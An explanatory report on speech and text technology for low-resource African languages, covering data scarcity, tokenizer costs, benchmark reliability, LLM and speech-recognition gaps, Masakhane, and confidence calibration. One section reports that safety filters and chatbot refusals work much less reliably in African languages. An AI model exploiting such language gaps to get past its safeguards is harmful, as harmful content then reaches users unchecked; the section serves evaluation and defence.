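# Low-resource African languages: the gaps in speech and text technology and the measures proposed to close them

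## What makes an African language low-resource?

A language is low-resource if it has little digital text, recorded speech, annotation or software, however many people speak it. Almost every African language is low-resource, including several with tens of millions of speakers. Machine translation, chatbots and dictation work worse in these languages than in English, if they work at all.

Estimates of the number of African languages run from about 1,250 to more than 3,000, depending on where one draws the line between a language and a dialect. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) uses 2,144, the count in the reference catalogue *Ethnologue*. Nigeria alone has over 500 languages.

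A language can be low-resource without being endangered. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) point out in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* that sociolinguists distinguish several conditions that engineers treat as one: a language can be endangered, seldom taught in schools, or short of data. Hausa, the main language of northern Nigeria and southern Niger, is low-resource but in no danger of dying out.

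### Many speakers, little text

*A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi, Olufemi et al., 2026) estimates that Hausa has 80 to 100 million speakers. Swahili, the common language of much of East Africa, has about as many, but only about 5 million people grew up speaking it. Afrikaans, which descends from Dutch, has 17.5 million speakers.

The order changes when the languages are ranked by amount of text. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a family of models for African languages and published how much text they found for each language, measured in tokens, the words or parts of words into which a model splits text. The table uses their counts from one source, WURA, a cleaned collection of African web pages and local news, because their total for Hausa leaves out a large source that they used for the other languages in the table. The speaker numbers,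 except Hausa's, come from Nekoto and colleagues.

| Language | Speakers | Tokens in WURA | Tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 17.5 million | 1,358 million | 78 |
| Swahili | 98.3 million | 1,087 million | 11 |
| isiZulu | 27.8 million | 98 million | 3.5 |
| Hausa | 80–100 million | 288 million | 2.9–3.6 |
| Igbo | 27.0 million | 69 million | 2.5 |

Afrikaans has about a fifth as many speakers as Hausa but nearly five times as much text. In May 2020, Nekoto and colleagues found no Wikipedia articles in either Damara, which has some 200,000 speakers, or Luo, which has 4.2 million.

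Text per speaker is a measure of neglect, but a model's training depends on the total amount of text. In MADLAD-400, another web collection, Yu and colleagues found 212 million tokens of Hausa and 4.4 million of Fongbe, which about 2 million people speak in Benin. The two languages have roughly the same amount of text per speaker. But Yu and colleagues included a language in their main models only if they could find at least 90 million tokens in total, so they included Hausa and left out Fongbe. A small language would need far more text per speaker than a large one to meet the same threshold.

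Even the little text that exists in a language may not be usable. Adjovi and colleagues catalogued about 170,000 words of Fongbe on the web, but about 134,000 of them are on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, whose terms forbid using the text to train models. That leaves about 36,000 words from other sites.

### From a pile of text to a chatbot

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Developers collect the text, pretrain the model on it, fine-tune the model for particular uses and test the result. A shortage can cause different problems at each step.

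A collection of text or recorded speech is called a corpus. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a text corpus for the eleven official written languages of South Africa. The researchers combined and cleaned public sources, then set aside 80% of the text for training, 10% for checking progress during training, and 10% for testing. They capped the checking and testing parts at two million tokens per language. Without the cap, the languages with the most text would have determined when training stopped and which version of the model was selected.

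Before training, software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Its vocabulary comes from a sample of text that usually contains a lot of English. Letter sequences that are common in the sample become single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) ran the same sentences in English and African languages through current tokenizers, and every African language tested needed more tokens per word than English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median was 1.88 times as many. Because companies charge by the token, speakers pay on every request for a shortage of text in their language that they can't fix themselves.

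That ratio can mislead when a single word in one language translates to several in another. The isiZulu word *masakhane*, for example, means "we build together", according to African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026). If a tokenizer cut it into four tokens and the English phrase into three, the per-word ratio would be four to one, but the isiZulu message would take only a third more tokens. Somide warns that word counts distort the measure for languages such as isiXhosa and Kinyarwanda, which build long words out of many parts, and also gives figures per character and per byte.

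Pretraining is the first and longest round of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across broad data. Few groups can afford to pretrain a model from scratch in an African language, so Yu and colleagues took existing models from Google, Meta and Alibaba and continued their pretraining on about 26 billion tokens, mostly text in twenty African languages. They capped the languages with the most text at roughly a billion tokens each and repeated the text of those with little, so that 92 million tokens of Tswana became 368 million. This repetition balances the mixture but adds no new text. A later version covered fifty languages. Neither version included Nuer, for which they had found 224,103 tokens, or Chokwe, for which they had found 33,366.

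Continued pretraining on text alone raised the translation score of the smallest Google model in the study from 36 to 63, but its share of correct answers to school mathematics problems rose only from 9% to 11%. So a lack of raw text mostly weakens a model's command of the language. Reasoning in the language seems to need other material too, and the scores improved further once the researchers added mathematics and computer code.

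Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, for one language or task. It usually depends on annotation, meaning labels or answers that people have added by hand, such as marking a word as a place name or a post as angry. These datasets can be small. Adjovi and colleagues cite a model that learned to pick out names in Fongbe from 1,000 annotated sentences and scored 71 out of 100. The main African collection has no Fongbe dataset for sentiment, while Hausa has several. A developer who wants to sort Fongbe complaints from praise has to train a model on another language and hope it also works on Fongbe.

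### Tests that mislead

Testing a model requires material that was not used to train it and people who can identify correct answers. Without a test set, no one can measure how badly the model performs.

Small test sets give only limited information about how well models perform. *AfroBench* (2023), a collection of tests covering 64 African languages, has 204 items per language for sorting texts by topic and 250 for mathematics. If a model gets 60% of 204 items right, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between models.

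A test set can also be large enough but drawn from the wrong kind of text. In 2020 Nekoto and colleagues reported on a system that translated English into Dendi, a West African language, after training on 6,937 sentence pairs. On test sentences from the same religious corpus as its training data, it scored 22.3 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. When a Dendi speaker corrected its translations of a COVID-19 questionnaire, the system scored 0.27 against the corrected versions.

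The second score is worse than it looks, because correctors start from the machine's output and would have left most of a passable translation unchanged. Part of the drop comes from the change of subject from scripture to medicine. The religious test can also underestimate a system, as it did for Yoruba, which scored 38.6 on that test and 85.9 on the questionnaire. None of these numbers is precise, because the questionnaire had 39 questions and statements and usually one evaluator per language. But the automatic score could not have shown that the Dendi system was useless for health information.

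Marivate, a co-author of the 2020 study, argues that people who can do this kind of judging are now a bottleneck alongside training data. The problem grows as models improve. A literate speaker can check a label, but checking a page of medical advice for accuracy, tone and safety requires much deeper knowledge of the language and the subject.

### Speech, and how to count its errors

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. As with LLMs, developers of many current systems first pretrain a model on recordings without transcripts, from which it learns the regular patterns of sound, and then fine-tune it on recordings with transcripts. Transcripts are the expensive part because someone has to listen to the recordings and type them out.

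Total hours of audio are a poor measure of how well resourced a language is, because recordings that suit one task may not suit another. The largest Hausa resource that Adjovi and colleagues list is 86.6 hours of studio-quality Bible reading by a single speaker. This is good for building a synthetic voice but poor for recognising a market trader on a bad phone line, and they rank varied Hausa speech among the most pressing gaps. Fongbe has 61 hours with French translations, which suit a system that turns spoken Fongbe into written French, but the dataset they describe for plain speech recognition has only about four hours. Their inventory doesn't include African Next Voices, a collection of 9,000 hours in 18 languages, including Hausa, that was released in late 2025 according to African Business. Semafor describes the recordings as conversations, so Hausa is better resourced than the inventory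 suggests.

The standard score for ASR is the word error rate (WER). One lines up the machine's transcript with what the speaker really said and counts the words that the machine replaced (substitutions, *S*), dropped (deletions, *D*) or added (insertions, *I*). The total is then divided by *N*, the number of words the speaker said:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters in place of words. Here spaces count as characters. Lower is better for both.

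Suppose a speaker says the isiZulu word *masakhane* ("we build together") and the system writes *masakhani*. The only word is wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 1/1, or 100%. Only one of its nine letters is wrong, so the character error rate (CER) is 1/9, or 11%. If a system transcribing the English version writes "we build togather", the WER is 1/3, or 33%, and the CER is 1/17, or 6%, counting spaces. Each system got one letter wrong, but the isiZulu system's WER is three times as high.

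Word-boundary errors can raise WER further. If the machine writes *masa khane*, it has replaced one word and added another, so WER is 200%. The only wrong character is the space, so CER stays at 11%.

Neither CER nor WER separates harmless errors from serious ones. In isiZulu, *siyahamba* means "we are going" and *niyahamba* means "you are going", said to several people. If a system confuses them, WER is 100% and CER is 11%, the same as for the harmless error *masakhani*, but this error changes the meaning. In a language that packs subject, tense and verb into one word, a single letter can express what takes a whole word in English. It therefore helps to see both rates, and a WER for isiZulu should not be compared directly with a WER for English.

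### Masakhane

*Masakhane* is also the name of the research community behind the 2020 translation study. It grew out of the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school, and spread through meetups, universities and Twitter. Few African researchers worked in the field at the time. Nekoto and colleagues cite a count in which African institutions made up 5 of 2,695 affiliations at the five main language-processing conferences in 2018.

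One diagnosis is that translation research needs people to write in the language, translate, choose and check the data, build the models and judge the output. English and French have people in all these roles, and they build on one another's work. For most African languages, several of these roles are filled by outsiders who can't read the language and don't notice when a corpus has mismatched sentences or mangled spelling.

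Masakhane tried to remedy this through participatory research, in which people without formal research training take part in every stage, from choosing the problem to interpreting the results. It set no entry requirements. Members met online every week, and newcomers used tutorials to train a translation model on Google's Colab service. Someone who joined because they wanted school materials in their own language might end up building the translation system. A Namibian member ran sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about clothing, songs and prayers, while a translator in South Africa's parliament helped open up records that were public in principle but hard to access.

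Within a year the community had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. It published 46 benchmarks, which are trained translation systems with scores that other systems can be compared against. Most of them translate from English into one of 39 African languages. Eleven volunteers, often with help from family and friends, evaluated 707 translations in ten days, and their evaluations included the Dendi result. The paper's first listed author is the symbol ∀, "for all", which stands for the whole community.

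The study's evidence is narrower than its reputation suggests. It measured success by the number of people, languages and outputs, and it shows that volunteers across a continent can build and check translation systems for languages that researchers had ignored. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether those systems were better than what a small paid team would have produced. But Masakhane has lasted, and African Business credits it with translation tools for over 48 African languages.

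### Two gaps, not one

The amount of text available varies widely among African languages, and the gap between two of them can be larger than the gap between one of them and English. In May 2020, English had about 100 times as many Wikipedia articles as Swahili. In the counts that Yu and colleagues published, Swahili has more than 80,000 times as many tokens as Chokwe.

The second gap is harder to see because most languages are never measured. Of the 2,144 languages, Marivate reports that at least 150 have any speech recognition, 64 appear in a major benchmark and 20 have a regional LLM. The LLM figure would be higher if it included the fifty-language version. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness, but it assesses only 58 of them individually, the 57 in FLORES-200, a widely used translation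 test, plus Nigerian Pidgin. Every other language goes into the bottom level by default. An average score for "African languages" therefore describes a few dozen of the better-supplied ones, and it can rise for years without any improvement for speakers of Chokwe.

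## How much worse are text tools in African languages?

The gap depends on the model, the task and the language. Across seven tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averages 81.0 out of 100 in English and 67.0 in fourteen African languages. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, averages 79.5 in English and 52.6 in the African languages. The two models score almost the same in English but 14 points apart in African languages, so English scores are a poor guide for choosing a model for Hausa or isiZulu.

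These averages appear in the readiness report, which Azime and colleagues wrote for Masakhane to decide which African languages future tests of AI safety should include. They ranked each language by the amount of web text in it, the quality of machine translation into it, its number of speakers, and whether a country where it is spoken has a national AI policy. They rated fifteen languages "fully ready", including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten are "mostly ready", such as isiXhosa and Twi, and 33 are "emerging", such as Wolof and Lingala. The rest are rated "foundational support needed".

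"Fully ready" means that researchers have enough to build a safety test in the language, not that the tools work well. The lower classes are rough, too. Chokwe has very little text but counts as emerging because it is included in FLORES-200, while Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, is in the bottom class because it isn't.

Azime and colleagues also compared African languages with those of seven other world regions, using earlier results for Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o. African languages scored lowest with every model on every task. Their average reading comprehension scores ranged from 61% to 77%, depending on the model, compared with 87% to 93% for the languages of western, northern and southern Europe. The gap was 30 points with one model and 10 with another. The languages of the Americas and Oceania were often the next lowest, at 62% to 81%.

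### The gap by task

The seven-task test is AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version of AfroBench. The table gives both models' scores, with the African-language scores averaged over the fourteen languages.

| Task | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African | Gap | Gemma 3, English | Gemma 3, African | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 3.4 | 79.6 | 55.2 | 24.4 |
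| Sorting texts by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 | 87.3 | 74.2 | 13.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 | 93.4 | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 | 74.2 | 44.4 | 29.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 | 65.5 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| School mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 | 87.6 | 47.5 | 40.1 |
| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 | 25.8 | 68.9 | 33.1 | 35.8 |

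GPT-4.1 is nearly as good in African languages as in English when it only has to pick a label. A bank could plausibly use it to route customers' Hausa messages to the right desk, because a few familiar words are often enough to tell that a customer has lost a card.

Mathematics is different because misreading one word can make the answer wrong. GPT-4.1 gets 18% of the problems wrong in English and 40% in the African languages. Translation has the widest gap for GPT-4.1, probably because the model has to write the language as well as read it. Azime and colleagues gave translation priority in their readiness classes for this reason. A test made up mostly of labelling tasks would therefore overstate how well a chatbot works for its users.

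### The gap by language

The average over fourteen languages hides most of the variation between them. Azime and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, isiZulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. It did worst in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo. In translation, Swahili scored well above the rest and Amharic fell sharply. Yoruba scored about as low as Wolof, but the researchers blamed known faults in the Yoruba part of FLORES-200, so the score may understate the model's ability.

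Scores differ more between languages on harder tasks. *IrokoBench* (2024), an earlier set of tests in African languages, includes school mathematics problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 82.8% of them in English, 76.4% in Swahili, 65.6% in Hausa, 12.8% in Wolof (the main language of Senegal) and 3.2% in Vai (a language of Liberia and Sierra Leone).

Small differences between these scores are an unreliable guide to how well a model understands each language. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2% in French, slightly below its score in Amharic. The model is unlikely to have understood Amharic better than French, so something else, perhaps the translations or the wording of the prompts, must have moved the scores by several points. An effect of that size is too small to explain the result in Wolof.

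A more basic failure is to reply in the wrong language. Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in many languages and used software to check the language of each reply. When prompted in French, Portuguese or Swahili, the model reliably answered in the same language. When prompted in Fon, Sotho, Swati, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara, it often refused, misunderstood or switched to English.

Errors in the checking software may account for some of these failures. In an April 2026 press release, the mobile operators' association GSMA warned that leading language-identification tools often mislabel African text as English or French, so a good reply in Bambara could count as a failure. Tigrinya is less likely to be mislabelled this way because it uses the Ethiopic script, although the software could still mistake it for Amharic. GSMA also said that the most advanced general models are roughly 30 points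 less accurate in African languages than in major world languages.

Most native speakers who filled in a questionnaire for the readiness report had difficulty finding material online in their own language. Google Translate was the tool respondents mentioned most often, and many doubted how well it worked.

### How far to trust the scores

Some of the English scores in AfroBench-Lite are implausibly low. Meta's Llama 4 got 97.6% of the English mathematics problems right but only 11.2% of the English exam questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. In English reading comprehension, GPT-4.1 scored 73.9%, while Gemma 2 9B, a small, older model, scored 93.7%.

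The most likely explanation is the format of the answers. If the scoring software accepts only a single letter and the model writes a sentence, the software can mark a correct answer wrong. This problem affects both English and African languages, so it could make the gap between them look larger or smaller.

Without reading comprehension and the exam questions, where the odd scores are, GPT-4.1's average gap rises from 14.0 to 15.5 points and Gemma 3's falls from 26.9 to 25.5, so GPT-4.1 still has the smaller gap. Llama 4's gap rises from 11.7 to 17.1. It seems to treat languages more equally than GPT-4.1 on the full test only because it fails two of the tasks in every language.

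The choice of languages also makes the average look better than it would for African languages as a whole. Nine of the fourteen are in the "fully ready" class, two are "mostly ready" and three are "emerging". None comes from the bottom class, which contains the great majority of African languages.

Most of the tests are also translated from English, so they are a poor measure of how well models handle the questions people in Africa would themselves ask. Native speakers wrote all the material for *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a set of 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about culture, covering 15 African languages and 12 countries. Downloadable models answered almost no questions about pictures correctly when the questions were written or spoken in an African language and the models had to reply in their own words. The pictures and the open-ended format must explain part of this failure, but translated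 multiple-choice tests would not have shown it.

All the models in AfroBench-Lite date from 2024 and 2025, and progress has been quick, so the scores of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash probably understate what the best models can do now. Between Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, which are the same size, the average score in African languages rose from 43.5 to 52.6, while the English score fell from 80.6 to 79.5. We can't tell from the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores whether Wolof has gained as much as Swahili.

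### Knowing when to ask a human

A tool that makes many mistakes can still be useful if its confidence shows which answers to doubt. A clinic could let a chatbot answer the questions on which its confidence is highest and pass the rest to a nurse. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested whether this could work in 16 African languages, using downloadable models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main test was AfriMMLU, which has 500 exam questions per language that professionals translated from MMLU.

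Grimbly measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the option it chose. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model was more confident about a randomly chosen question it got right than about a randomly chosen question it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Across seven models, the AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

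To see what this costs in practice, Grimbly held each model to its own English error rate. The model answers its most confident questions first and stops when it can't go further without exceeding that rate. The share it can answer is its coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \max\{\kappa : r_{\text{African}}(\kappa) \le r_{\text{English}}\}$$

Here *κ* is a share of the African-language questions, taken in order of confidence; $r_{\text{African}}(\kappa)$ is the error rate on that share; and $r_{\text{English}}$ is the error rate on all the English questions. Average coverage was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%), so on average more than nine in ten questions would still go to the clinic's nurse.

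Low accuracy accounts for about half of the shortfall in coverage. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in English and 35 right in isiZulu. If its confidence ranked the isiZulu answers perfectly, it could give all 35 correct answers and 15 wrong ones without exceeding its English error rate of 30%, for a coverage of 50%. Grimbly's models were about half as accurate in African languages as in English, and a perfect ranking would have given them 50.8% coverage. The remaining drop, to 7.6%, occurred because their confidence was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

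A common remedy is recalibration, which rescales confidence so that a model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Grimbly found that it cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.05 in the African languages. Coverage hardly moved, because rescaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. A well-calibrated isiZulu chatbot could therefore still be useless for deciding which questions to hand to a nurse. Asking the models to state their confidence in words gave a larger mismatch on comparable questions, 0.56 against 0.43 for the probabilities.

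The reason for the poor ranking is less clear. Models may be bad at estimating whether their answers in African languages are correct, or the questions may be harder in those languages. Confidence is also a bad guide on hard questions in English, where the AUROC for the hardest tenth was 0.54, lower than the average for African languages.

The results depended heavily on how Grimbly adjusted for difficulty. When the English set included just enough hard questions to bring English accuracy down to the African level, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared. When Grimbly instead compared questions of equal difficulty in English, judged by how often other models got them wrong, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained. The models still answered the African versions less accurately at almost every level of difficulty, so the study can't tell whether the remaining gap arises because confidence is a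 weaker guide to correctness in African languages or because the questions are harder in those languages.

The difference matters to a researcher who wants to fix the problem. For the clinic, coverage is 7.6% either way.

Larger models didn't close the gap in this study. Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in African languages. Machine-translating the questions into English first added about nine percentage points of accuracy in the eight models below 32 billion parameters.

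The 7.6% applies to multiple-choice questions and to fairly small models, most of them from the Qwen family. It is also a little too high, because Grimbly set the cut-off after seeing which answers were right. A stronger model should do much better. GPT-4.1 scored 60.2 on the African exam questions in AfroBench-Lite and 71.4 on the English ones, so its coverage would be about 84% if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one. AfroBench-Lite doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show how close GPT-4.1 would come to that figure.

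### Do models built for African languages do better?

In September 2026 the South African startup Vambo AI released MORENA, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that anyone can download. Vambo trained it from scratch on English, French and 12 African languages, including Hausa, isiNdebele and Nigerian Pidgin. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Africa's AI moment has arrived* that MORENA beat larger models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Vambo co-founder Isheanesu Misi said it outperformed a Google model eight times its size "on African text modeling" (allAfrica, *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages*, 2026).

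Text modelling here means predicting text. The score that 葉 (2026), in *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益*, reports is in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

*B* is the length of the text in bytes, the units computers store it in, and *p* is the probability the model gave each token $t_i$ after seeing the tokens before it. Better predictions give a lower score. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. MORENA scored 1.408, ahead of 25 other models, and 葉 puts the computing cost of developing it at about $40,000.

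That is impressive for the money, but a model can predict Hausa text well and still be bad at answering questions in Hausa. When Yu and colleagues gave a small Google model more African text, its translations improved greatly, but its mathematics hardly improved. Vambo recommends fine-tuning MORENA, which suggests developers should treat it as a starting point. A fair test of usefulness would compare fine-tuned versions of MORENA and its larger rivals on the same tasks.

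MORENA also predicted text better than Lugha-Llama-8B, another model adapted to African languages, in 8 of its 12 languages. It is unclear how strong a baseline Lugha-Llama-8B is. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) reports the best results among models of similar size on IrokoBench, and a web post by the model's makers reports gains of up to eight percentage points on AfriMMLU over Llama-3.1-8B, the Meta model it was adapted from. But Grimbly found that it did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, even in English, and so excluded it from the analysis. On AfroBench-Lite, the model averages 31.3 in English and 21.0 in the African languages.

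Answer format is again a likely cause. A model trained mainly to continue text may rank the right answer first when researchers compare the probabilities of the options, but still fail to give a clear answer when asked for one. If so, the training improved the model's knowledge, but people who typed questions into it would see little benefit.

Africa-centred models did worse than general models in one test of teaching African languages. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) had models tutor learners of ten African languages and used GPT-5.2 to grade the lessons. The four Africa-centred models from Yu and colleagues scored 32 to 41 out of 100, while general models scored 51 to 60. Gemma 3 12B scored 59.9, but the version that Yu and colleagues had trained further on African text scored 32.3.

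The learners and the tutor in this test both speak English. Belay and colleagues suggest that the African training didn't suit such a task, and that its mathematics, code and synthetic text may also have hurt. Other results support this view, as the test seems largely to reward clear, friendly explanations in English, a skill that further training can damage. Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny general model, scored 50.7, and Gemma 3 12B did about as well in Lingala as in Hausa. A test that depended heavily on knowing the languages would probably show larger differences. The result is weak evidence of how the models would serve a Hausa speaker who writes in Hausa.

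Training for a specific task works better. Belay and colleagues fine-tuned two general models on tutoring conversations generated from African dictionaries. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 58.5 to 69.9 and Gemma 3 12B's from 59.9 to 65.9, although the test conversations came from the same process as the training ones. Wang, Ajibola and colleagues (2025), in *The African Languages Lab*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to translate from English. Across 31 languages, its scores rose by an average of 23.7 points on chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure like BLEU that also counts shared sequences of letters. The model's makers had not explicitly trained it on any of these languages, so it had a lot of room to improve. After fine-tuning, its translations were competitive with Google Translate's in several languages.

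### Safety filters that stop working

Companies often put a second model, called a filter or guardian model, between a chatbot and its users to flag anything in the conversation that breaks the rules, such as dangerous medical advice. A filter that works in English can miss the same advice in an African language.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in this role. The researchers started from questions that 155 health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. One question concerned a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their youth protects them from the health risks. GPT-5 wrote a short set of rules for each question. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which a chatbot follows the rules and another in which it breaks them. The researchers used Google Translate to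 translate the rules and conversations into African languages, and kept ten of the languages for the test.

The scores are F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flags that are correct, and recall *R*, the share of cases that the filter catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table gives F1 on a 0-to-100 scale for some of the models. DeepSeek-3.1 is a general model, and the others are specialised filters.

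| Model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The test's design implies that half of the conversations break the rules. If so, a filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67, and only DeepSeek-3.1 in this table clearly beats that when everything is in an African language. NeMoGuard's score drops most sharply, but it was already failing in English, and it applies its own fixed categories instead of the test's rules.

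The result for gpt-oss-safeguard 120B is more worrying because a company that tested it only in English would have good reason to trust it. Its score falls by 14 points when only the conversation is in an African language, and by another 30 when the rules are too. A developer using this filter could avoid the second drop by keeping the rules in English. But DynaGuard, another filter that accepts custom rules, scored higher with rules in African languages (75.4) than with rules in English (67.8).

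Google Translate may have caused some of the errors. Only four native speakers checked translations, each reading 20 examples in Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba or Hausa. The researchers used these checks to set a minimum automatic score and discarded every translation below it, which left 98 of the 388 Igbo examples. Bad translations that survived would make the filters look worse than they are. But real users mix languages and use slang, which might be harder to filter than tidy machine translations.

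There is less evidence on health. In English, the models misjudged 5.7% of the health conversations on average, slightly less than the 6.5% for politics and government. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that health standards vary less from place to place. More consistent standards wouldn't help a patient whose language the tool can't handle, as with the Dendi translations of the COVID-19 questionnaire. Chatbots also refuse harmful requests less reliably in many low-resource languages than in English.

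Failure rates vary between languages as much as ordinary scores do. When both the rules and the conversations were in the local language, the models misjudged 24% of cases in Swahili, 32% in isiZulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja, a major language of Malawi. Azime and colleagues class Nyanja as one of fifteen fully ready languages.

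## How much worse is speech recognition?

The best publicly downloadable speech recogniser for a typical African language gets about one word in three wrong, compared with about one in fifty for a good recogniser on English audiobooks. Long words explain part of the difference, but the recogniser for the African language also gets about one character in eleven wrong.

The African figures come from *PazaBench*, for which Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research Africa in Nairobi ran 52 downloadable models on 199,438 recordings in 39 languages. The recordings come from six public corpora and include both people reading aloud and conversation. The largest model in Omnilingual ASR, a family that Meta released in November 2025, had the lowest character error rate (CER). Across the languages, its median CER was 9% and its median word error rate (WER) was 34%, compared with a WER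 of 32% for a variant of the same model.

The results by language family look far worse:

| Language family | Languages | Median CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European (only Afrikaans) | 1 | 56.1% | 96.3% |
| Niger-Congo (such as Swahili and Yoruba) | 26 | 66.5% | 98.9% |
| Nilo-Saharan (such as Luo) | 3 | 79.0% | 99.8% |
| Afroasiatic (such as Hausa and Amharic) | 9 | 96.4% | 100.0% |

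A system that wrote nothing would have an error rate of 100%. These figures result from pooling all 52 models, including 19 trained only on English.

Leaving out the English-only models wouldn't help much, though. The middle-ranked model has a median CER of about 70% among all 52 models and 74% among the 33 multilingual ones. Multilingual models often cover many languages but few African ones. Whisper-large-v3, a widely used OpenAI model, supports 99 languages but has a median WER of 98% here. Only 11 of the 52 models have a median CER of 20% or less, all of them from Meta: nine Omnilingual models and two from the earlier MMS (Massively Multilingual Speech) family. The next best model has a median CER of 46%. The family medians therefore show what a developer risks by picking a well-known model without checking, but not how well the best models perform.

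These error rates are also a poor basis for comparing the language families. A model that writes only Latin letters will get almost every Arabic character wrong, however well it handles the sounds. This weakens Muchai and colleagues' conclusion that a language's script can matter more than its amount of training data, which they base on Arabic and Amharic having some of the highest error rates. When a single model is trained on all the families, Afroasiatic languages still do worst, but by a much smaller margin. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports an average CER of 11.8% for Afroasiatic, 9.3% for Atlantic-Congo, the branch that includes Swahili and Yoruba, and 4.4% for Nilo-Saharan.

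### Overlap between training and test data

Meta's models may lead partly because of the data they were trained on. Keren and colleagues list ALFFA, FLEURS, Common Voice, NaijaVoices and African Next Voices among their training sources. The same five projects supply all six corpora in PazaBench, which counts the Kenyan and South African parts of African Next Voices separately. Meta did not necessarily train on the test recordings, since most corpora set a test portion aside. But recordings from the same project tend to share topics, equipment and spelling conventions, which makes the test easier for models trained on that project's data.

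Leakage is a more serious concern for NaijaVoices, which has no official test portion. Muchai and colleagues tested on a 3% sample of the corpus, which Meta had already used for training, so many of the sampled recordings were probably in Meta's training data. They make up 29% of all the test recordings but cover only three of the 39 languages, so they can't have moved the median across languages very far. Muchai and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is possible and advise readers to treat the scores as relative comparisons, but those comparisons would also be skewed if the leakage favours one family of models.

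WAXAL, a corpus of people describing pictures, is a cleaner check because it came out after Omnilingual. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Omnilingual model on it in 19 languages and found an average WER of 52.3%. Overlap can't explain the whole gap between 34% and 52.3%, because the languages differ from those in PazaBench and some have very little speech data. For a developer working with a new kind of recording, 52.3% is the safer estimate.

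Keren and colleagues claim that Omnilingual covers more than 1,600 languages. They use a 10% character error rate (CER) as a rough mark of quality. Their best model did better than that in 236 of the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed training speech, but in only 195 of the 546 with less than ten hours. The PazaBench result shows that a system can meet this mark and still get a third of the words wrong.

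### Accuracy, speed and cheap hardware

The most accurate models are slow. Muchai and colleagues measured speed by the inverse real-time factor:

$$\text{RTFx} = \frac{\text{length of the recording}}{\text{time taken to transcribe it}}$$

The best Omnilingual model has a word error rate (WER) of 34% and an RTFx of 7.5, which means it transcribes a minute of speech in eight seconds. Another Omnilingual model of similar size has a WER of 39% and an RTFx of 128. The smallest has a WER of 54% and an RTFx of 639.

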